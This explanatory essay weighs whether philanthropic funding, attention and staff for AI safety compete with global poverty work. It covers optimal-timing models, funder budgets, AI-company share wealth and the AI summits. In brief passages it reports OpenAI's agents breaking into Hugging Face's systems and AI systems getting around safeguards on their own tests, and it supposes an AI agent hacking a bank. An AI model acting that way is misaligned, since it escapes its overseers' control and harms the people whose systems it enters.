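That calculation allows only two options, now or never. His next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long they should wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
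|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

People should delay launching advanced AI as long as another year of safety research would save more lives than other causes of death would take that year. If research cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth each year, they should launch once the risk is down to about 19%, because another year would lower it by only about two percentage points, which is no longer enough to outweigh the deaths from other causes.

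However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying in each year, which means that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die every year. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of people. At that rate, if the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The right figure is somewhat lower because the people alive today will die faster as they age, but correcting the death rate can still lengthen the wait from under a year to most of a decade.

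Discounting also lengthens many of the waits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, people should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. Bostrom then allows for safety research to speed up once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. Under many assumptions, the best policy then becomes to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full use. In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

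Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay before launching advanced AI, because people who are poor, old or ill have less to lose and less time left. The argument depends on new treatments reaching them soon. Effective HIV treatment became available in rich countries in 1996, but few Africans received it before 2004. A poor patient who dies before a cure reaches her gains nothing from an early launch, but has faced the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

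In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's numbers, and also complains that it leaves out future generations and reduces what people want to how long and how well they live. Many people would refuse a large risk of extinction even for a thousand years of life, partly because they care about what comes after them. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

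In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more complicated view. His paper does not recommend a policy. It lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to less careful countries or to the military, or becoming a permanent ban. Even someone who correctly calculated the best date for superintelligence would still need the consent of the people affected, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent for an operation that would help.

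### The price of a year's delay

A simpler calculation shows what divides the two sides. If a safe superintelligence would quickly prevent nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths in its first years, that threshold would fall to about 0.08 points.

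Counting later generations changes the answer much more. If together they count for ten times as much as the present one, a delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.07 percentage points. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers all the people who could live if humanity settled space, and concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would end a chance to settle space that would otherwise last for billions of years.

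His two papers do not contradict each other, because he counts different people in each. The older result also depends on humanity having a very long future. If humanity could expect only another 500 years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about five years.

A donor who funds a campaign to pause AI faces this conflict, but she can avoid much of it by funding safety research that does not slow AI down. Someone who puts present poverty first might oppose the campaign for the sake of the poor and still agree that AI laboratories should spend more on safety.

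### Whether reducing poverty also makes humanity safer

Some people hope that donors do not have to choose between reducing poverty and reducing AI risk, because a healthier and richer world would also be better at handling dangerous technology. Countries with less poverty may be more stable and more willing to cooperate. Better clinics and laboratories in poor countries can spot a new disease before it spreads, whether it arose naturally or someone used AI to design it. Aschenbrenner's argument that growth eventually leads people to spend more on safety also supports this view.

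The link between reducing poverty and reducing the risk of catastrophe is plausible for pandemics but weak for a loss of control over AI in the next 20 years. According to the World Bank, a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI systems. Providing malaria nets in Congo does little to make those companies more careful, and a young girl whose life is saved in 2027 will still be a child in 2035. Faster economic growth may also bring dangerous technology sooner.

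Gregory Lewis gave a more general reason for doubt in a 2016 essay, "Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence". He imagined someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts and, when asked about human welfare, claims that it is also the best way to improve that. Projects differ so much in what they achieve that the best one for one aim is unlikely to be the best for another. If there were 1,000 possible projects and their effects on poverty and on AI risk were unrelated, the chance that the same project was best for both would be 1 in 1,000. The effects are probably not completely unrelated, but anyone who already wanted to fund bed nets should be wary of concluding that they are also the best protection against AI.

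The same suspicion applies to an AI safety donor who says her work is also the best thing anyone can do for the poor. She has to support that claim with a break-even calculation instead of assuming it.

A smaller overlap could still matter. Suppose that ending extreme poverty cost $2 trillion and lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each $1 billion would lower that chance by 5 in a million and save an expected 40,000 people alive now, about a fifth as many as GiveWell's programmes save directly for the same money. That would be a substantial extra reason to fight poverty. But if $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 20 in a million, a donor whose main aim was to prevent extinction would do four times as well by funding AI safety.

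## Whether the two causes compete for money

The break-even calculations assume that every dollar spent on AI safety could have bought nets. That is true for a donor deciding what to do with her own money, but it may not be true of the two causes as a whole, because some of the money for AI safety comes from people who would never have bought nets.

### Displacement

The test is displacement: if AI safety gets one more dollar, how much less does poverty work get than it would otherwise have had?

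displacement = (poverty funding without the extra AI money − poverty funding with it) ÷ extra AI money

If a foundation has a fixed budget and funds only these two causes, each extra dollar for AI risk takes a dollar from poverty work, so displacement is 1. If it also funds cancer research, some of the dollar may come from there, which would make displacement lower. If the dollar comes from a separate donor who cares only about AI, displacement is zero. Displacement can be negative if worry about AI draws in a rich donor who then gives to poverty work too.

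When a foundation's budget grows, AI spending can displace poverty spending even if neither falls. Suppose its total spending rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, and it doubles its spending on bed nets and on AI risk from $500 million to $1 billion each. If it would have spent all the new money on nets had it not become more worried about AI, then nets get $500 million less than they would have, and displacement is still 1 because each added dollar for AI would otherwise have gone to nets.

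The number matters most to someone who is trying to persuade other people to fund AI safety. If displacement is 0.2, raising $1 billion for AI safety costs poverty work $200 million, or about 40,000 lives at $5,000 each. To save as many present lives as that, the $1 billion has to lower the risk of extinction by 5 in a million instead of 25. (This leaves out whatever the other $800 million would have done.)

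### How much each cause gets

| Money | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Official aid from rich countries | 2025 | $174.3 billion |
| Gates Foundation, all programmes | 2025 | roughly $10 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | 2025 | over $1 billion |
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety | 2025 | about $570 million |
| GiveWell's grants | 2025 | $418 million |
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety, expected | 2026 | about $1.9 billion |

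The Gates figure is inferred from Smith's (2026) interview with Alexander Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger said that Coefficient Giving was "about 10% of a Gates Foundation" in 2025. The totals for AI safety add up the funder estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). They count some money twice because some funders give through others, and the 2026 total includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation.

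Official aid was about 300 times philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025, so the two causes hardly compete for money worldwide. The amounts are much closer among donors who follow GiveWell's advice. Philanthropists gave more to AI safety in 2025 than GiveWell granted to all its programmes.

AI companies also spend money on safety, but outsiders can't easily count it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does its safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. That makes the spending hard to separate from the rest of the research budget. Some companies also support outside researchers. Manifund lists a pledge by the chipmaker NVIDIA to provide computing power, valued at $250 million over five years, for safety and security research in Britain. Probably little of this would otherwise have gone to malaria nets.

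The same is probably true of Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long given mainly to reduce existential risk. He is funding $34 million of the grants in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is funding another $29 million. His case is different because he and his wife, Cari Tuna, also fund most of Coefficient Giving's spending on global health.

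### Coefficient Giving's two budgets

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, by Manifund's estimates. It is also one of GiveWell's largest funders, so if the two causes compete for money anywhere, they should compete in its budget.

| Year | Committed to GiveWell's recommendations | Committed to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $100 million | $168 million |
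| 2025 | about $100 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion | over $1 billion expected |

The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 come from dividing a three-year commitment of $300 million evenly across the years. The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical research, security and training people for the field. The table understates Coefficient Giving's spending on poverty because, besides GiveWell's recommendations, it also funds work on economic growth, lead poisoning, aid policy and new vaccines.

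AI safety got about three and a half times as much as GiveWell's recommendations in 2025, and the two are getting roughly equal amounts in 2026. Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of its expected giving, according to *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). It raised that to $1 billion in July, and in November it added $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's ordinary grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria programmes in 2027 and 2028.

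The AI grants have also become much larger. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and announced its $212 million share of the large grant for nets in Congo. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

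In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster on health mainly because it expects much more money for global health later, from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and from other donors. If saving a life costs $5,000 now and will cost $10,000 once that money arrives, $100 million saves 20,000 people today and only 10,000 later. Charities also need time to hire staff and move into new regions before they can use larger sums. Reid adds that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to give their money away faster.

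AI is also a reason to spend money on poverty sooner. Coefficient Giving thinks that a safe transition to advanced AI could make the world so rich that poor people need much less charity. Money for global health would then do more good this year than in 2040. This belief about AI increases present spending on poverty, whereas it would reduce that spending if the two causes simply competed for money.

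### What growth in both budgets shows

Some people in the effective altruism movement objected to the $1 billion. One thought the money would do more good over ten years in AI, biosecurity or American democracy. Others replied that Coefficient Giving's budget had grown so much that the gift took little from those causes, and the critic then withdrew most of the objection. Another critic thought the programmes were excellent but worried that the gift made the field more dependent on two closely connected organisations. This critic argued that people with millions to give should now build new charities instead of adding to GiveWell's funds.

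The reply about the growing budget is plausible for 2026. Coefficient Giving is still short of staff to make AI grants, and hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unspent, according to its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. GiveWell's grants take little of Coefficient Giving's staff time because GiveWell does the investigating. But unspent money can be saved, and a billion dollars that goes to bed nets now cannot pay for AI safety in 2028, when there may be enough staff to spend it.

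Both budgets grew, so AI safety can expand without poverty programmes shrinking. But this growth doesn't show that displacement is zero, because nobody knows what Coefficient Giving would have given to GiveWell if it had no interest in AI. Rising wealth increased both budgets, so they would have grown together whether each dollar spent on AI safety displaced a full dollar of poverty funding or none. A better test would be a year in which the AI budget changed for reasons unrelated to wealth or to poverty.

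Some evidence suggests that the two causes compete for money. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", though nearly every fund has more money in 2026. The organisation divides its budget (worldview diversification), which limits how much one cause can take from another, but the shares can change.

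Coefficient Giving's minimum standard for health grants shows how a change in its health budget would reach GiveWell. It now requires a grant to buy a year of healthy life for at most $100, up from about $50 until July. When the health budget shrinks, it lowers this limit, and programmes near the limit lose their funding. It tightened the standard in 2023, listing falling assets and "shifting allocations in our portfolio" among its reasons, but did not name the causes that gained.

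Changes in the standard affect GiveWell's funding more than most grantees', because Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly with extra money at GiveWell than in its own programmes. Suppose GiveWell can spend four times as much before its next dollar does half as much good, while vaccine research can spend only twice as much. Halving the standard would then quadruple GiveWell's grant and only double the researchers'. If Coefficient Giving later doubled the standard, GiveWell would lose three-quarters of its grant and the researchers half of theirs.

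In April 2023, GiveWell expected to raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient Giving, but it raised $307 million. The shortfall has no visible connection to AI. Some donors may have switched to AI safety, but they may equally have become poorer or preferred something else.

Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half of the AI safety grants expected in 2026. If each dollar it spends on AI safety takes 40 cents from poverty work, and other donors' AI safety grants take nothing, then each dollar spent across the field takes about 20 cents on average. The 40 cents is a guess, and there is no published figure to check it against.

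### The new AI fortunes

Much more charitable money may soon be available. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, and it says about half of its staff take part (Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

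In October Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund that will hold 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing value, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% over a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company grew to $2.25 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, worth about $158 billion, more than double its initial value.

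None of this money has to go to poor countries. Anthropic mentions large gifts to charities, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will decide how to spend the money, though it has ruled out lobbying and political donations.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, while *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put it at about $220 billion in May. These figures imply that OpenAI is worth $500 billion and about $850 billion, respectively. The foundation's main programmes aim to cure diseases, protect society against risks from AI, and support civil society.

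Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth will add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. She expects about $370 billion in new charitable assets and assumes their owners will spend a tenth of them each year. At 5% a year, the minimum that American law generally requires of private foundations, the same assets would provide $18.5 billion. One contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* considers a rate of about 10% reasonable, but warns that actual outcomes could differ greatly from any single estimate because they depend on the value of two companies.

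A pledge, a share that its owner can sell, and a grant that has reached a charity are very different things:

| Source | Pledged or announced | What stands in the way | Paid or granted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | They have to carry out the pledge | No total published |
| Anthropic's staff | Shares worth billions | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 | No total published |
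| OpenAI Foundation | $815 million in seven commitments | It had approved agreements for over $750 million | Nearly $200 million by late September 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, for GiveWell's recommendations | $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 | GiveWell has to find and check the programmes | $373 million in 2026, by 30 November |

The OpenAI Foundation has paid out about 0.15% of the lower estimate of its stake. It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for its AI programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

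Pledges can also fail. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Stock doubts that everyone will resist the temptations of sudden wealth, and remarks that people who want to do the most good can often persuade themselves that their own comforts serve that end. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* raises the possibility that much of the money will sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them delay passing the money to charities.

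Even so, a small share would matter. Peter Singer told Pollard that this was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa*, the Africa Jobs Fund guesses that about $5 billion a year could reach projects in sub-Saharan Africa, which would nearly double private philanthropy there. Researchers at the Center for Global Development argue that donors could use $50 billion a year well. One proposal in the center's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* is to develop and distribute new vaccines for diseases that affect the poorest people.

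### Poverty programmes that depend on AI shares

In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the organisation describes its forecast of future funding as a product of three uncertain numbers:

money for global health = value of the assets × share given away soon × share of that for global health

If donors with $370 billion in assets give away a tenth each year, and a fifth of that goes to global health, global health receives $7.4 billion a year. If share prices halve, donors give away a twentieth, and a tenth of that goes to global health, it receives $0.9 billion. None of these changes is extreme by itself, but together they remove seven-eighths of the money.

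Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the money may never arrive. In July it called the $1 billion a one-off surge and said its expectations depended on "some extremely volatile assets". It thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. A charity that hires hundreds of people based on this forecast takes a real risk, because children will still need nets if AI shares fall. Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included, but having several funders would not provide much protection if they all held AI shares.

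So funding for the two causes may rise and fall together. A crash in AI shares would hurt AI safety groups and malaria charities in the same year, even if no donor moved money from one to the other.

One arrangement connects the two causes directly. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work. In October 2026 it announced that it will normally donate any shares it receives this way to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), the charity distributing the nets in Congo, so that neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds. The aim is to keep its work on AI policy independent. If Coefficient Giving owned part of an AI company, people could suspect it of favouring rules that raise the company's value.

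Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way before the end of 2027, according to Manifund. Suppose it invests $300 million and the shares sell for half that. AMF would get $150 million, enough to save about 30,000 lives at $5,000 each. Every dollar of AI investment would then add 50 cents to poverty work some years later. The companies may also fail and leave AMF with nothing. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), AMF tells its supporters that the gift will produce no cash for some time and that it still needs their donations.

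### The conflict of interest

The rule about new investments does not settle the larger question of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tuna were among the earliest investors. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit that their spokesman has declined to name, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

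Bass (2026), a hostile critic who posted his accusations on X, says that Good Ventures holds the Anthropic stake, and that the stake has grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures funds much of the AI safety field. Bass concludes that groups such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic independently because they or their funders would lose money if the company failed. He also accuses the same network of paying journalists to spread alarm about AI and then selling the remedy.

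Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a more careful version of the criticism. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which expects its own growth to come partly from AI fortunes. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI therefore depends more and more on how highly investors value AI companies.

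Moskovitz replies that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and he has said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Moving the shares to a nonprofit means the couple will not profit personally. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He thinks philanthropy has to pay for outside scrutiny because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

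These replies deal with personal gain better than with an institution's interests. A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises, and its grantees know this. But Bass does not show that any evaluator changed a finding, and a funder who publicly calls for a slowdown is not acting as if the share price came first. Bias could also make a funder with a stake in Anthropic glad to pay for a damaging investigation of OpenAI.

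Some funders avoid the problem by refusing the money. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to make about $100 million available for AI safety in 2026, accepts nothing from the major AI companies or their employees. A malaria charity that did the same would turn away money that could save many lives. It also has less reason to refuse, because it does not judge AI systems. But if it accepted the money, it could become reluctant to support rules that might lower the value of its largest donors' shares.

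### Whether AI safety spending caused the aid cuts

Official aid fell by about $52 billion in 2025, after adjusting for prices. Redirecting all of that year's philanthropic grants for AI safety to poor countries would have replaced about 1% of the lost aid.

The money also came from different sources. Governments cut the aid, while private donors such as Moskovitz paid for most of the AI safety grants. Britain, which made deep cuts, said it did so to pay for defence. Governments do run AI safety institutes, but nothing in the public record shows a government taking money from its aid budget to fund one.

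The influence that can be traced is that of government aid cuts on private giving. In his 2025 letter, Berger lists the retreat of government aid as one reason Coefficient Giving now sees more projects worth funding, and he told Smith that some of the American aid programme's work had been "catastrophically cut". Coefficient Giving's $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations comes to $1.5 billion a year over three years, about 3% of the fall in official aid in 2025.

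## Whether they compete for attention, staff and political effort

A cause can lose political attention and staff even if its budget is safe, because parliaments deal with only a few subjects at a time and a graduate can take only one job. Critics have long accused people who warn of AI catastrophe of taking attention that other problems need, though these critics seldom mean poverty.

### The charge of distraction

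In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in an open letter for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* answered in June that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quote and dispute that line in *Nature and the Machines*.

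Most of the risks these critics raise come from AI itself. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, complained about people "ignoring active harms right now". The article gives racist and sexist bias as examples. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West worries that a few companies will dominate the market, creative workers will lose their jobs, and companies exaggerate what their products can do. She thinks talk of long-term risks distracts from the regulation needed now.

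The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that the wish to build artificial general intelligence can be traced to the eugenics movement, through a set of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their view that the people building it harm marginalised groups while "using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the criticism, arguing that this vision of a saved humanity leaves out Black people. Where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. The point about accountability is stronger, since a company might talk about saving humanity to avoid questions about a biased product.

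*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks whether the threat from AI is as pressing as the pandemic, nuclear war or climate change. The same question applies to malaria, because ministers who spend time on AI have less time for other problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today, in which such talk does so by increasing hype and investment in AI. The paper questions both steps. The success of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't necessarily distract from present harms, because it can also draw more attention to AI's faults. But the paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

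How much attention an AI catastrophe deserves depends mainly on how likely it is. A 5% chance would justify a lot of attention even if other problems got less as a result, but if the chance is close to zero, the attention is wasted whether or not it is taken from other problems.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person read either five headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real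 headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05.

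| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
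| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms suggests that the headlines distracted people from them. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. There, whichever headlines people had read, they thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

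Reading five headlines in a survey is limited exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants could also give every danger a high rating without having to choose between them, whereas a legislator who spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

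Conclusions about poverty are even harder to draw. Worry about one danger from AI may spread to others because they share a cause, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as the normal pattern. Malaria has no such link to AI, so reading about rogue AI gives people no reason to think about preventing it. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social issues were, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis only on ratings of AI. The experiments do make it less likely that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among issues, which is one way AI could have crowded out concern for the poor.

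### Attention outside the laboratory

Events after the spring of 2023 also give little support to the charge. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after existential risk became news. In data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most other subjects, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. These figures control for general interest in AI, but another factor could have affected several kinds of search at once.

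Funders and policymakers also continued to address AI's present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. In November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so these commitments came too soon to show a slower shift in funding away from present harms.

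This evidence also concerns rival worries about AI. World leaders' speeches give one rough measure of attention in general. At the UN General Assembly's main week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Speaking time is limited, so AI probably displaced some other topic. To find out whether it displaced poverty, someone would have to count how often the same leaders mentioned aid, hunger and disease in both years, and then separate the effect of AI from that of wars and budget cuts.

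### Careers

Competition is easier to see in career advice. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The main reasons given in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* are that AGI could plausibly exist by 2030 and that there is limited time to influence it before governments settle on laws. The organisation would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, and it accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post by a newcomer to effective altruism, reports that about 80% of new content would be about AGI. The newcomer thought the change might be justified but objected to how little say the community had in it.

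How much other causes lose depends on the task. A researcher who writes an article about AI can't write one about global health in the same hours, so for articles the trade-off is almost one for one. Listing a malaria job on the 80,000 Hours job board takes hardly any effort away from AI, and the board still includes such jobs, though they now have to meet a higher standard. Old articles also remain online. The change was smaller than it may look, because the organisation had ranked AI first since 2016 and its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI.

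The loss to poverty work depends on what readers of the new advice would have done otherwise. Suppose the advice leads 100 people into AI safety, and without it 80 of them would have worked for software companies, 10 in other causes and 10 in global health. Displacement from poverty work is then 0.1, and most of the loss falls on software companies. A survey of how many effective altruists work on each cause therefore can't measure displacement unless it also asks what they would have done otherwise.

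The two causes need quite different skills. Handing out 92 million nets in Congo takes health workers, lorry drivers, and managers who know the provinces and can run a household survey. Few of them could swap jobs with a machine-learning engineer doing alignment research. The causes compete more for economists, grantmakers, policy staff and people who can start an organisation. They also compete for students who haven't yet specialised. A gifted 20-year-old can still become an epidemiologist or an AI researcher, but switching at 35 might take her years of retraining.

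Staff can be a tighter constraint than money. A foundation whose shares double in value can double its grants, but the number of people with ten years' experience of controlling AI systems cannot grow that quickly. A donor can also move a tenth of her budget from one cause to the other, while an employee usually has to switch completely.

Losing one such person can set poverty work back as much as losing a large donor. Suppose a grantmaker in global health directs $20 million a year to programmes that save a life for $5,000. If she leaves for AI safety and her successor's choices cost $6,250 per life, the same budget saves 3,200 lives a year instead of 4,000. That is the same loss as a $4 million cut in annual donations. Counting only people alive today, her new job makes up for this if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million each year. If an equally good successor is available,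 global health loses almost nothing.

Someone undecided between the causes can also work on one and donate to the other. An AI safety researcher who earns $150,000 and gives a tenth of it to GiveWell's programmes saves about three lives a year.

### The AI summits

Governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 for the first in a series of international summits on AI. The British hosts devoted three of the four sessions on risk to dangers that could become catastrophic, and one to democracy, human rights and fairness. They said other international bodies were already dealing with problems such as discrimination and misinformation. In their declaration, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI.

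The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. In the petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, campaigners complain that economic interests pushed safety aside in Paris. They quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who said "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley." The campaigners wrote before the New Delhi summit, so the petition shows only what they feared would happen there. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and has promised to focus on trustworthy and inclusive AI.

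Governments meanwhile returned to AI safety in other meetings. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international body to oversee them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Finland and Norway had led the effort, and by 20 November 32 states had signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites, as a reason for concern, AI systems that got around the safeguards on their own tests. In November several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a French appeal and promised ways to shut down their systems. A French safety group thought the appeal was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

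Later that month Barbados and the United Nations held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks. The summit also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' capacity to build and use AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed shared regional pools of the specialised chips that AI requires.

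Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, considers safety and inclusion inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mottley also wants small states to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and thinks an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacks a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

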